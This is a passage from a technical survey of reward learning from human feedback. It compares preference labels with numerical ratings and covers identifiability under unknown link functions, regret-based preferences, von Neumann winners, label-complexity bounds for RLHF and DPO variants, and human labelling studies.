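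Noise in people's choices helps reveal how far apart two rewards are, because people make more mistakes when the rewards are close. Under the Bradley–Terry model, they would prefer A to B 60% of the time if the rewards were 1 and 0.6, and 55% of the time if they were 1 and 0.8. But converting these percentages into reward differences requires knowing the link function, and the other result shows what can go wrong when the link function is unknown.

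In that proof, people prefer A to B 70% of the time, B to C 80% of the time, and A to C 90.3% of the time. With the logistic link function, the rewards are 0.847, 0 and −1.386. The alternative link function is a straight line, 0.5 plus the difference in reward, whose slope falls to about half once the difference exceeds 0.3. It produces the same three percentages from rewards of 0.2, 0 and −0.3. B's position on the scale from C to A is 0.62 in the first case and 0.60 in the second, so a gamble with a 61% chance of A is worse than B under one link function and better under the other. (The printed proof has the gamble's two probabilities the wrong way round. With only a 39% chance of A, B would be better in both cases.)

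In this example, the wrong choice loses only about 1% of the difference in reward between A and C. The uncertainty is much greater if the link function could be any increasing function. We can then infer from the labels only that B's reward is further from C's than from A's, because people choose correctly between B and C more often than between A and B. This puts B above the halfway point, so any gamble with more than a 50% chance of A could be better or worse than B. Gambles with a 50% chance or less are worse under every link function. Labels on more outcomes would narrow the range, since two pairs with the same percentage must have the same difference in reward.

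*Sign-SZPO* (2025) presents a method for learning when the link function is unknown. It uses preferences to estimate the sign of a difference between policies, without trying to recover the full numerical rewards. However, Wang, Liu and Jin's result applies to every algorithm, so such a method can find the best policy only under further conditions on how preferences relate to average reward.

To avoid both problems, Wang, Liu and Jin assume that the link function is known and that its slope stays above some positive minimum. The logistic function meets this condition over any limited range of rewards, but the minimum can be tiny. People choose the better item 99.3% of the time when the difference in reward is 5, and 99.8% of the time when it is 6, so it takes many labels to distinguish the two. For this reason, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen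 and Ton, 2024) recommends comparing items that are fairly close in reward. By its formula, a small error in the estimated probability causes an error in the reward difference that is about 25 times as large when the probability is 99% as when it is 50%.

### Trade-offs across prompts

How much better one answer is than another matters even when a chatbot faces no gambles, because training that improves its answers to some prompts can make others worse. The developer then has to weigh the gains against the losses. Whitfill and Slocum prove that ordinal labels are not enough to settle such trade-offs in general.

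They start from the developer's preferences between whole models, where a model gives a probability for every answer to every prompt. If these preferences satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility theory (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence), there is a reward function $r$ such that the developer ranks models by

$$U(\pi) = \sum_x \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\, r(x,y).$$

A theorem shows that no algorithm using only ordinal labels can select the developer's favourite model for every possible preference and every set of available models.

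The proof needs only two models and two prompts. The first model has the better answer to the first prompt, and the second model has the better answer to the second. One developer values the improvement on the first prompt at 5 and on the second at 1, while another developer has the opposite values. They agree about which answer is better on each prompt, so they produce identical datasets, and any algorithm must select the same model for both. But the first developer prefers the first model and the second prefers the second, so the algorithm is wrong for one of them.

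Whitfill and Slocum also show how much freedom the reward function has. Two reward functions represent the same preferences between models if and only if

$$r^{(1)}(x,y) = a\, r^{(2)}(x,y) + b(x), \qquad a > 0.$$

To prove this, they mix two models in some proportion. Under either reward function, the mixture's utility is the average of the two models' utilities, weighted in the same proportion, so utility under one reward function must be a straight-line function of utility under the other. Varying the answer to a single prompt then shows that, apart from the factor $a$, the two reward functions can differ only by a constant for that prompt.

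The constant $b(x)$ is the one that the Bradley–Terry loss leaves undetermined. It does no harm here because every model has to answer every prompt, but the factor $a$ must be the same for all prompts. If the scores for medical prompts were half as large as they should be, every ranking within a prompt would still be correct, but the developer would give medical improvements too little weight.

### How far the theorem reaches

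In their abstract, Whitfill and Slocum extend the conclusion to any algorithm that relies only on ordinal comparisons, but their proof covers only labels without noise, where each label records the developer's true preference and repeating a comparison always gives the same answer.

The counterexample fails when labels are noisy and repeated and the link function is known. Under Bradley–Terry, the first developer would choose the better answer 99.3% of the time on the first prompt and 73% of the time on the second. The other developer's percentages would be reversed. The two datasets would therefore differ, and the log-odds would recover the values 5 and 1. The fitted scores would then have a common scale and one free constant per prompt, which is enough for the uniqueness result.

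Inferring numeric rewards from choice frequencies depends on the same link function applying to every prompt. Whitfill and Slocum argue that how often people choose an answer is a poor measure of how much the choice matters. People might choose an answer without an obvious spelling mistake nearly 100% of the time, and choose an answer without dangerous medical advice just as often, though avoiding the dangerous advice matters far more.

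One can express this objection by letting the noise level $s_x$ vary between prompts, so that the log-odds of a choice are the difference in reward divided by $s_x$. A difference of 2 with a noise level of 2 gives log-odds of 1, while a difference of 1 with a noise level of 0.5 gives log-odds of 2. The reward model would then assign the smaller improvement twice the reward difference of the larger one. If the noise levels are unknown, so is the reward scale for each prompt, and the theorem's conclusion holds again even with unlimited labels.

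Their other objection is that real datasets usually contain one comparison per pair, which is too few to estimate a frequency. This is less serious, because a reward model can learn from similar pairs. Sun and colleagues prove that if the true reward is a sufficiently smooth function of an embedding (a list of numbers that represents the prompt and answer), a Bradley–Terry network recovers reward differences over most of the data as comparisons accumulate, even if no pair appears twice. But the proof assumes the Bradley–Terry link, so it does not answer the objection about importance.

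### When order is enough

Sun and colleagues argue that for many purposes, developers do not need reward differences at all. They propose order consistency as the goal, which requires that for any two prompt–answer pairs,

$$\big(\hat r(x_1,y_1) - \hat r(x_2,y_2)\big)\big(r(x_1,y_1) - r(x_2,y_2)\big) > 0.$$

The learned score $\hat r$ must be a strictly increasing function of the true reward $r$. Labels can be noisy, and the link function can be unknown, as long as people make fewer mistakes as the difference in reward grows.

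This goal allows simpler training methods. Sun and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier to predict whether an answer won its comparison, without showing it the other answer, and used the predicted log-odds of winning as the score. They compared this method with Bradley–Terry in over 12,000 runs, using six language models and two datasets. Existing reward models replaced human labellers. The classifiers generally selected better answers, but Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

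All these runs used best-of-N sampling with 500 answers per prompt, partly because reinforcement learning would have required fine-tuning a language model for each run. The results therefore support order consistency for choosing among a trained model's answers at inference. Sun and colleagues also apply the argument to contextual bandits, in which a system makes one choice per situation and receives an immediate reward. The argument holds there if the system can always take the best option, but it does not extend to training with a penalty, to actions with random results, or to a model that must trade off performance on one prompt against performance on another.

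Whitfill and Slocum's theorem is consistent with this. A developer who picks the best answer to each prompt separately never has to make a trade-off between prompts. Sun and colleagues' condition also covers comparisons between answers to different prompts, and the order of those answers can be enough to settle some trade-offs. If the answers to one prompt are worth 1 and 0, and the answers to another are worth 0.8 and 0.2, the order of all four shows that the first difference is larger, because the first range contains the second. But if the answers are worth 1 and 0.4 for one prompt and 0.6 and 0 for the other, the ranges only overlap, and the order does not show which difference is larger.

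### Judging decisions instead of outcomes

Knowing the link function doesn't help much if people are judging something other than reward. When people compare clips of behaviour, developers usually assume that the preference depends on the total reward within each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people also consider whether the decisions were good. One of their examples compares a car speeding towards a brick wall with a car that avoids an imminent crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward because it ends before the crash, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

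Their alternative is that preferences depend on regret, which measures how far a clip's decisions fall short of the best ones. Let $V^*(s)$ be the average future reward from state $s$ under the best policy, and $Q^*(s,a)$ the average future reward from taking action $a$ first and following the best policy afterwards. The regret of a clip is

$$\text{regret} = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big],$$

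and the probability of preferring one clip to another is the logistic function of the other's regret minus its own. Suppose that each step costs 1 until a vehicle reaches its destination. Two steps towards the destination and two steps away from it both have a total reward of −2. The first clip has a regret of 0 and the second a regret of 4, because the second vehicle has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back.

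Regret-based labels can also show whether a gamble is better than a certain outcome. Knox and colleagues consider a safe action worth 0 and a risky one that has an equal chance of losing 10 or winning a prize, which is worth 11 in one version of the task and 9 in the other. The risky action is better only when the prize is worth 11. Noise-free labels based on total reward rank the win first, the safe result second and the loss last in both versions, so they don't show which action is better. Regret-based labels rank both risky clips, including the one that ends in a loss, above the safe clip when the prize is worth 11 and below it when the prize is worth 9.

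Knox and colleagues prove that a complete set of regret-based labels, with or without noise, always identifies a reward function with the right optimal policies. But labellers must already recognise the best decisions, which is a strong requirement for tasks people cannot do well themselves.

To see how people judge, Knox and colleagues taught volunteers a delivery game with rewards in dollars and asked them to compare short clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The average loss was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for total reward and 0.69 for random guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50% for the choice the person made. The regret model is better, but neither model predicts individual choices well. With large training sets, both led to nearly optimal policies, and with small ones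 the regret model did so more often. This is good evidence that people look beyond the reward within a clip, though it comes from a single simple game.

In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) examine what happens when people judge by regret but the developer assumes they judge by total reward. The learned score then approximates the optimal advantage, $A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$, which is 0 for the best action in each state and negative for every other. Using the exact advantage as a reward keeps the same policies optimal, because the best policy earns a total of 0 and any mistake reduces the total. Learning can also be faster, because the score for each action already reflects its long-term consequences.

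Problems arise when the estimate is slightly wrong. Comparisons between clips of equal length do not determine the constant in the scores, so the best action may score a little above or below 0. If the system can collect a positive total by repeating a loop, it gains by never finishing the task. If every loop has a negative total, it gains by finishing, even when it should continue. Knox and colleagues tested this explanation in 1,080 runs on small grid tasks, comparing a policy that maximised the sum of the scores with one that took the highest-scoring action in each state. The two performed differently in 75 runs, and the explanation correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of them. Including steps after the end of the task, with a reward of 0, moved the best scores closer to 0 but did not remove the problem.

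For chatbots, developers usually treat each reply as a separate decision and do not add up scores over a conversation. This makes sense if the scores are advantages, which already account for the rest of the conversation, but it is hard to justify if they are rewards, since later turns matter too. The training code is the same either way. The difference would matter if a developer began adding up scores over several replies, because a constant error in every score could then encourage the chatbot to prolong conversations or cut them short.

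### Cyclic preferences and the von Neumann winner

When preferences are circular, no scores can reproduce even the direction of every preference. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that a group's preferences can be circular although each individual's are consistent. Suppose a third of labellers rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A.

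Wang, Liu and Jin therefore consider a different goal, the von Neumann winner. This is a policy, usually a random mixture of answers, that wins at least half of its comparisons on average against any other policy. Formally, it solves

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi'}\big[P(y \succ y')\big].$$

One can think of this as a game in which two players each choose a policy, and a player's payoff is the probability that people prefer that policy's answer to the other's. If both players choose the von Neumann winner, neither can gain by switching, so their choices form a Nash equilibrium. Von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem guarantees that such a winner exists, even when preferences are circular.

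For example, suppose that people prefer A to B 60% of the time, B to C 80% of the time, and C to A 70% of the time. The von Neumann winner gives A half the time, B a third of the time and C a sixth of the time. Against a policy that always gives A, its chance of winning is

$$\tfrac12(0.5) + \tfrac13(0.4) + \tfrac16(0.7) = 0.5,$$

and the result is the same against B or C. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each pair would rank B first, because B has the highest overall win rate. A policy that always gave B would lose to A 60% of the time.

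*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) applies this idea to language models. It replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes two answers and outputs the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. In practice, training also penalises departures from the reference policy, as *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) describes. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024) also trains towards the von Neumann winner. How much this helps depends on how cyclic people's preferences are, and the cyclic part was small in the Chatbot Arena votes that Xing analysed.

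The von Neumann winner needs no link function, because its payoffs are the preference probabilities. If there is a true reward and actions have deterministic results, it is also the optimal policy, as Wang, Liu and Jin observe, but it may not be if results are random. In the gamble at the start of this section, noise-free labellers would prefer the gamble's result to B 70% of the time, whether B was worth 0.6 or 0.8. The von Neumann winner would therefore gamble in both cases, although B has the higher average reward when it is worth 0.8. In Whitfill and Slocum's medical example, noise-free labels would likewise make the chatbot with better wording the winner.

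## How many labels each format needs in theory

If there is a true reward and the developer knows the link function, enough preference labels determine the best policy, but this could still take far more preference labels than ratings. Theorists prove bounds on the number of labels needed. An upper bound gives a number that is always enough for some method, and a lower bound gives a number below which a method fails on some problem. Most of the results below are upper bounds, so a huge number may come from a loose proof rather than a hard problem.

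### The Preference-to-Reward interface

Wang, Liu and Jin prove that an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can learn from preference labels if a small program, which they call the Preference-to-Reward interface, sits between it and the labellers. Each time the algorithm tries a course of action, or trajectory, the interface has to return a numerical reward.

The interface starts with a set of all the reward functions that the developer considers possible and a reference trajectory $\tau_0$, produced by acting at random. It handles each new trajectory $\tau$ as follows:

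1. It computes $r(\tau) - r(\tau_0)$ for every reward function still in the set. If the results all lie within a small tolerance of each other, it returns one of them and leaves the labellers alone.
2. If they differ by more, labellers compare $\tau$ with $\tau_0$ many times. The interface converts the share of wins into a reward difference by inverting the link function, and returns that difference.
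3. After such a query, it removes the reward functions that fit the measured differences badly.

For example, if $\tau$ wins 731 of 1,000 comparisons against $\tau_0$, the Bradley–Terry model gives a reward difference of 1.0. This rules out reward functions that put the difference near 3. If the remaining functions put the next trajectory between 0.48 and 0.55 above $\tau_0$, and the tolerance is 0.1, the interface returns a number in that range without a query. Every number it returns is relative to $\tau_0$, but shifting all rewards by the same constant does no harm.

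The guarantee keeps two costs apart. An environment sample is one run of the system in its environment, and a query is one judgement by a labeller. Take any algorithm that finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best, even when each reward it receives is wrong by up to $g(\varepsilon)$. With the interface, it needs no more environment samples than before. The number of queries, leaving out constants and logarithms, is at most

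$$\frac{d^2}{\alpha^2\, g(\varepsilon)^2}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the smallest slope of the link function over the possible reward differences. The eluder dimension $d$ measures how often, in the worst case, a new trajectory can still provide information that the earlier ones did not. If the reward is a weighted sum of $k$ features, $d$ is about $k$. It appears squared because roughly $d$ trajectories trigger queries, and the number of comparisons for each is also proportional to $d$.

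The proof assumes that the link function is known and has $\alpha$ above zero, that the true reward is in the starting set, and that repeated comparisons of the same pair give independent answers.

Wang, Liu and Jin conclude that learning from preferences takes little or no extra resources, which is true of environment samples but not always of labels. In one of their examples, the reward is a table with a separate entry for each of $S$ states and $A$ actions, and a run lasts $H$ steps. The bounds are $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$ runs and $H^2S^2A^2/(\alpha^2\varepsilon^2)$ queries. With 100 states, 10 actions, 10 steps and an $\alpha$ of 0.2, the bounds give 2,500 queries per run. The interface is more attractive when the reward is much simpler than the environment. If a robot's reward depends on five features but its movements take millions of runs to learn, the number of queries depends on the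 five features and the required accuracy, not on the number of runs.

Wang, Liu and Jin also modify one learning algorithm to use single comparisons directly, without first turning them into accurate rewards. The modified algorithm's query bound grows in proportion to $d$ instead of $d^3$, but now also depends on how hard the environment is to learn.

### Biased ratings and unbiased preference labels

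The interface replaces an exact reward. Ji and colleagues instead compare preference labels with human ratings that can be wrong. Their learner has a fixed dataset and must choose one answer for each prompt.

An older model of ratings adds a fixed personal bias and some random noise to the true reward. The bias can place a worse answer above a better one for good, and then no number of ratings would help. Ji and colleagues instead write a rating as

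$$\tilde r = h(r, \epsilon), \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal N(0, \sigma^2),$$

and assume that the average rating $\bar h(r)$ always rises with the true reward $r$. Bias can stretch or squeeze the scale but can't reverse the order of the averages. The noise is symmetric, but it may depend on $r$ and may produce extreme ratings more often than a normal distribution would.

The learner averages the ratings of each answer, subtracts a penalty that is larger for answers with fewer ratings, and picks the answer with the highest result. The penalty is meant to stop an answer from winning because of one lucky rating.

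The penalty can fail when the noise is extreme enough. Ji and colleagues prove this under partial coverage, where the dataset must include the best answers but may contain little data on the rest. For a dataset of $n$ ratings, they construct a prompt with $n^2$ possible answers. On average, half the ratings go to the best answer, and the others are spread so thinly that, with probability at least about 1/e, no other answer has more than one. The penalty for an answer with one rating grows like $\sqrt{\log n}$, but the highest of about $n/2$ such ratings grows at least as fast as $\log n$. When $n$ is large enough, some poor answer therefore beats the best one despite the penalty, and the expected loss is a constant fraction of the reward range.

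More ratings could still help on a given problem, because the number of answers in the construction grows with the dataset. Ji and colleagues also show that a learner who knows the shape of the noise can avoid the failure by using a larger penalty. On a five-point scale, a penalty based on the width of the scale would be enough, because no rating can fall outside it.

Another of their theorems assumes full coverage, with ratings spread evenly over all answers. In its example, true rewards $r$ lie between 0 and 1, and ratings are $r^2 + r^2\epsilon|\epsilon|$, which average $r^2$. Ji and colleagues conclude that the loss can fall no faster than $n^{-1/4}$, whereas for unbiased preference labels it falls as $n^{-1/2}$. Halving the loss would take 16 times as many ratings but only 4 times as many preference labels. This is because squaring shrinks the differences between low rewards. Answers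 worth 0.2 and 0 differ by 0.04 in average rating, but answers worth 0.1 and 0 differ by only 0.01. Halving the reward difference thus divides the rating difference by four, and detecting the smaller difference takes 16 times as many ratings if the noise stays the same.

In the published example, however, the noise shrinks with $r^2$, so ratings near the bottom of the scale are almost exact and the slow $n^{-1/4}$ rate disappears. The printed proof uses answers worth $\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12 + \sigma n^{-1/4}$, where the curve isn't flat. With $\sigma = 1$ and 10,000 ratings, these answers are worth 0.5 and 0.6. Their average ratings are 0.25 and 0.36, and the difference has a standard error of about 0.011, so the learner would almost never choose wrongly. The $n^{-1/4}$ rate holds for a squared scale with constant noise, but only when the answers that matter are near the bottom.

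The preference result has gaps of its own. Its bound includes the number of prompt–answer combinations, and it becomes empty if a prompt has $n^2$ answers, so it doesn't show that preference labels would succeed in the construction where ratings fail. The bound on the loss also contains the factor

$$\frac{1}{\gamma} = 2 + e^{R\sqrt{SA}} + e^{-R\sqrt{SA}},$$

where rewards run from 0 to $R$ and $SA$ is the number of combinations. For $R = 1$ and 100 combinations, this is about 22,000. Much of that is probably an artefact, because the proof comes from a more general setting and two rewards between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than 1.

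### The same bias in both formats

The main difference between these results lies in what they assume about people. The ratings follow a distorted reward with possibly extreme noise, while the preference labels follow the Bradley–Terry model with the true reward. Ji and colleagues therefore also analyse a biased Bradley–Terry model, in which people choose according to the same distorted reward that they use for rating:

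$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(\bar h(r_1) - \bar h(r_2)\big).$$

(In this formula, $\sigma$ is the logistic function; elsewhere in this comparison, it is the noise level of the ratings.) The distortion that slowed learning from ratings now slows learning from preferences too. On the squared scale, answers worth 0.2 and 0.1 have distorted rewards of 0.04 and 0.01, so people would prefer the better one 50.7% of the time instead of 52.5%. Finding out which is better would take about 11 times as many preference labels.

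Their theorem for this case covers one prompt with two answers, distorted rewards between 0 and 1, and equal numbers of ratings for each answer. It states that, for the same reliability in identifying the better answer,

$$\frac{n_{\text{rate}}}{n_{\text{pref}}} < 0.25\,\sigma^2.$$

With $\sigma^2 = 1$, a task that takes 400 preference labels would take fewer than 100 ratings. Learning from ratings would take fewer labels than learning from preferences for any $\sigma^2$ up to 4.

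The figure of 0.25 is too favourable to ratings. The proof counts the ratings of each answer separately instead of adding them up, and one step gives a quarter of the number required by the inequality it cites. Correcting both errors puts the ratio between about $0.29\sigma^2$ and $0.5\sigma^2$. The proof also uses a loose bound for preference labels, which overstates how many are needed by a factor of two to three. With normally distributed noise and exact error rates in place of that bound, the ratio is between $0.96\sigma^2$ and $\sigma^2$.

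If the distorted rewards differ by 0.5 and $\sigma = 1$, identifying the better answer with 95% reliability takes about 43 ratings in total or about 42 preference labels, so the formats are about equally efficient at $\sigma^2 = 1$. That level of noise is high, because the standard deviation of a rating is as large as the whole reward range. If ratings on a five-point scale are typically off by one point, $\sigma$ is 0.25 and ratings need only a sixteenth as many labels as preferences.

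But this calculation depends on how reliably people choose. With rewards between 0 and 1, the Bradley–Terry model implies that people prefer the best possible answer to the worst only 73% of the time. If they instead do so 99% of the time, the reward range is 4.6 Bradley–Terry units, a one-point rating error is 1.15 units, and $\sigma^2$ is 1.3. Preference labels then have a small advantage for answers of similar quality. The theorem gives both formats the same bias, but it doesn't determine how noisy people's ratings are compared with their choices.

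Ji and colleagues infer from the practical success of preference-based methods that real preference labels probably contain less bias and noise than ratings. This is a reasonable guess, but only measurements of people doing both tasks can confirm it.

### Why large reward ranges are expensive

Many bounds for learning from preferences grow exponentially with the range of rewards, because large gaps take so many labels to measure. The table shows how many Bradley–Terry labels it takes to estimate a reward gap with a standard error of 0.5.

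| True gap | Better answer wins | Preference labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 16 |
| 1 | 73% | 20 |
| 3 | 95% | 89 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 602 |
| 10 | 99.995% | about 88,000 |

For large gaps, the estimate depends on counting the rare comparisons in which the worse answer wins. This precision requires about four such wins, and at a gap of 10 they happen once in 22,000 comparisons. In practice, labellers' occasional mistakes would far outnumber them. Ratings with a noise level of 1 require 16 labels whatever the gap, eight for each answer. If the noise grows in proportion to the range, the number of ratings required grows with the square of the range, which is still much slower than the exponential growth in comparisons.

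The query bound for the Preference-to-Reward interface can become very large when people compare whole trajectories. With rewards of up to 1 per step, two trajectories of 10 steps can differ by 10. The smallest slope of the logistic function over that range, $\alpha$, is then 0.000045, so the factor $1/\alpha^2$ in the bound is almost 500 million.

When one answer is much better than another, a single label is usually enough to identify it, and a developer who only wants the better answer does not need to know the size of the gap. Many more labels are needed when the two best answers have each been compared with a poor one instead of with each other. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) attributes the exponential scaling to such comparisons. Suppose two answers are worth 10 and 9, and people compare each with an answer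 worth 0. The win rates are 99.995% and 99.988%, and telling them apart would take tens of thousands of labels. Comparing the two good answers directly gives a 73% preference for the better one, which about ten labels would reveal. The interface is designed to compare every trajectory with one produced at random, so it makes the kind of comparison that needs many labels.

### Adding accurate rating gaps

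Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, study datasets in which each pair has a preference label and a rating gap, the difference between the two answers' ratings. They start from a known bound for DPO. With $N$ pairs, the loss compared with the best policy is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{C\, R_{\max}^2\, e^{4R_{\max}} \log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}}.$$

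Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, $C$ measures how poorly the dataset covers the policies under consideration, $|\Pi|$ is the number of those policies and $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure. Raising $R_{\max}$ from 1 to 5 multiplies the required number of pairs by about 220 million.

One of their methods, ML-RDPO, adds a squared error to the DPO loss. Let $g_\theta$ be the reward gap implied by the policy, which is the quantity inside the logistic function in DPO, and let $\hat g$ be the rating gap. The loss on a pair is

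$$-\log\sigma(g_\theta) + \frac{(\hat g - g_\theta)^2}{2V},$$

where $V$ is the variance of the noise in the rating gaps. The logistic term becomes nearly flat once the policy strongly favours the preferred answer, and then it hardly distinguishes a gap of 5 from a gap of 10. The squared term distinguishes them equally well at any size.

The resulting bound replaces the range-dependent factor with

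$$\min\{R_{\max}^2\, e^{R_{\max}},\; R_{\max}^2 + V\}.$$

For $R_{\max} = 10$ and $V = 1$, the exponential expression is about 2.2 million and the other is 101, so taking the minimum makes the bound on the number of pairs about 22,000 times smaller. If the ratings are very noisy, the minimum is the exponential expression, and the method does about as well as preferences alone. ML-RDPO then reduces to a version of DPO with a limit on the implied gaps, but the exponent in its bound is $R_{\max}$, compared with $4R_{\max}$ in the DPO bound. This suggests that much of the size of the DPO bound comes from the proof.

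The improvement comes from the ratings, not from combining them with preferences. Viano and colleagues note that the same argument gives a bound without the exponential for a method that uses only rating gaps.

Ratings are "accurate" in the proof's sense only if the gaps between them are normally distributed around the true reward gaps, in the same units as the Bradley–Terry rewards. A one-point difference would have to correspond to the same change in log-odds anywhere on a five-point scale. The squared scale in Ji and colleagues' example breaks this assumption, and collecting more ratings would not correct the error.

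Their other main method, RDPO, makes no assumption about how the rating errors are distributed. It subtracts a multiple of the rating gap inside the logistic function, so the preference labels need to account only for what the ratings leave unexplained. Its bound is

$$\sqrt{C \cdot \min\{\text{Err}_{\text{DPO}},\ \text{Err}(\hat r)\}},$$

where $\text{Err}_{\text{DPO}}$ is the DPO term from above, without $C$, and $\text{Err}(\hat r)$ is the average squared error of the rating gaps. The DPO term shrinks as pairs accumulate, but the rating error does not. Ratings therefore help most when pairs are few or the reward range is large. To get the better of the two terms, the developer has to weight the ratings according to their error, which is unknown in practice and has to be found by tuning. The weight also changes the strength of the penalty for leaving the reference policy, so the bounds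 for RDPO and DPO do not refer to exactly the same objective.

### Removing the exponential without ratings

Chen and colleagues avoid the exponential with preference labels alone by choosing better comparisons. Their algorithm, SE-POPO, collects new labels during training. In each round, the policy being trained writes one answer and a fixed opponent writes the other. The policy learns to beat this opponent about as often as the best possible policy would. If the opponent is poor, a high win rate guarantees only that the new policy is better by some constant amount. The new policy becomes the opponent for the next round, and after about $R_{\max}$ rounds the opponent is good enough for close comparisons.

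The proof relies on a lemma that if an answer's reward is at most 1 higher than the opponent's, the gap between its reward and the best answer's is at most $20R_{\max}$ times the gap between their win probabilities. The exponential conversion is necessary only when the answer's reward is far higher than the opponent's.

The number of labels for a loss of at most $\varepsilon$ is then of the order of

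$$\frac{d\,R_{\max}^7 \log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $d$ is now the number of features that determine preferences and $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate reward functions. Chen and colleagues describe this as the first bound for the Bradley–Terry model that grows polynomially with the reward range. It settles a question of principle, but a seventh power is still large. Ignoring constants, $R^7$ exceeds $e^R$ until $R$ reaches about 22, where the worst answer would beat the best about once in four billion comparisons.

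Their experiments, in which a reward model replaced human labellers, support the idea about opponents. When one answer in each pair came from the initial model, the rewards of the trained policy's answers barely changed between the second and third rounds of training, but they kept improving when both answers came from the latest policy. SE-POPO won slightly more comparisons on held-out prompts than DPO with repeated rounds of labelling (73.3% against 72.4%).

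The exponential remains in some later work. In *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) also measure loss in win probability, and direct the policy towards answers unlike those in earlier comparisons. Their formula for the uncertainty about a reward gap divides by the smallest slope of the logistic function, which can be almost as low as $e^{-S}$ for a reward scale of $S$. In practice, they replace this factor with one estimated from past comparisons.

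Choosing new opponents requires new labels, which a developer with a fixed dataset can't collect. Viano and colleagues report a conjecture that the exponential is unavoidable in that case. The conjecture concerns the worst dataset, and some fixed datasets need far fewer labels. If a dataset compares neighbours in a chain of answers worth 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 10, the developer can add the estimated gaps. About 2,000 labels along the chain measure the total gap of 10 as precisely as 88,000 direct comparisons, provided the Bradley–Terry model holds at every step.

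Another approach is to record how long each choice takes. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) uses a model in which evidence accumulates in the labeller's mind until it reaches a threshold for one item or the other. Ignoring the times leaves the Bradley–Terry model. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses a similar model, in which the evidence starts at zero, drifts at a speed equal to the reward gap, and triggers a choice at $\tfrac12$ or $-\tfrac12$. The average end point divided by the average time equals the reward gap. When nearly every choice is the same, the end points provide little information about the gap's size, but the times keep getting shorter as the gap grows. Under this model, estimating a gap of 5 with a standard error of 0.5 takes about 41 labels with times and 602 without, while a gap of 10 takes about 80 with times and 88,000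 without.

These numbers assume that the developer can observe decision time alone. Recorded times also include the time it takes to read or view the items. With two long chatbot answers, differences in reading time could easily obscure differences in decision time.

### What counts as one label

Counting labels gives ratings and preferences equal weight, but a labeller reads one answer to give a rating and two to give a preference. If a preference takes $c$ times as long as a rating, then in the corrected version of Ji and colleagues' matched case, ratings take less total time for close answers when the noise variance $\sigma^2$ is below $c$. If labellers spend all their time reading, $c$ is 2, so ratings take less time up to a noise variance of 2. If people hesitate over numbers but see at once which of two short clips is better, $c$ could be below 1. The value of $c$ has to be measured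 by timing people at work.

The amount of work also depends on how often people reread the same answers. Rating eight answers to a prompt takes eight readings, while comparing every pair separately takes 56. A labeller who ranks all eight may read each only once, and the ranking orders all 28 pairs, but these are not 28 independent labels. Under the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings, the ranking gives only four independent comparisons, between pairs that share no answer.

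Wang, Liu and Jin use this property by placing several copies of the same two trajectories in one ranking, which reduces the number of queries roughly in proportion to the number of items ranked. They doubt that this would work with people, who would be unlikely to rank identical copies independently. A similar doubt applies to the repeated comparisons in the Preference-to-Reward interface, because one person asked the same question 1,000 times would mostly repeat the first answer. The developer would need many people, each of whom would have to look at both trajectories, and their disagreements might reflect different tastes instead of random error.

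Labels can also cover different amounts of behaviour. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, prove that learning from preferences between whole trajectories takes the same order of trajectories as learning from each trajectory's total reward, ignoring a constant that depends on how sharply preferences respond to reward. They also construct two-step tasks in which learning from the total reward takes exponentially more trajectories than learning from a separate reward for each step. In those tasks, choosing between one label per trajectory and one per step matters far more than choosing between numbers and preferences. An experiment that compared ratings of single replies with preferences between whole conversations therefore could not separate the effect of label format from the effect of how much behaviour each label covers.

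## Studies of people giving ratings and preferences

Whether ratings or preference labels take less work depends on how noisy, biased and slow people are at each task, which has to be measured. The most useful studies collect both kinds of label on the same items. Their results differ a good deal, partly because a "rating" can be anything from one quick number to a long checklist.

### Agreement and time per label

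In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked 15 experts in traditional Chinese painting to judge 150 paintings, with five experts and 50 paintings in each of three genres. Each expert first rated the paintings from 1 to 5 on four aspects, such as brushwork and composition, and on overall quality. Reference paintings showed what each score meant. After two days' rest, the same expert compared 612 pairs of the same paintings on the same five criteria, with ties allowed.

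The experts agreed with each other more when they compared paintings than when they rated them. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, averaged 0.795 for rankings built from comparisons and 0.697 for rankings built from ratings. The comparison rankings used 612 judgements per expert and the rating rankings only 50, but Zhao and colleagues report that comparisons still produced more agreement when both formats had the same number of judgements. Familiarity may still have helped, because the experts already knew all the paintings by the time they compared them. For a closer test, each expert's ratings can be used to work out which painting they favoured in each of the 612 pairs. All five experts agreed on 28.7% of pairs by this method, and on 42.4% when they compared the paintings directly.

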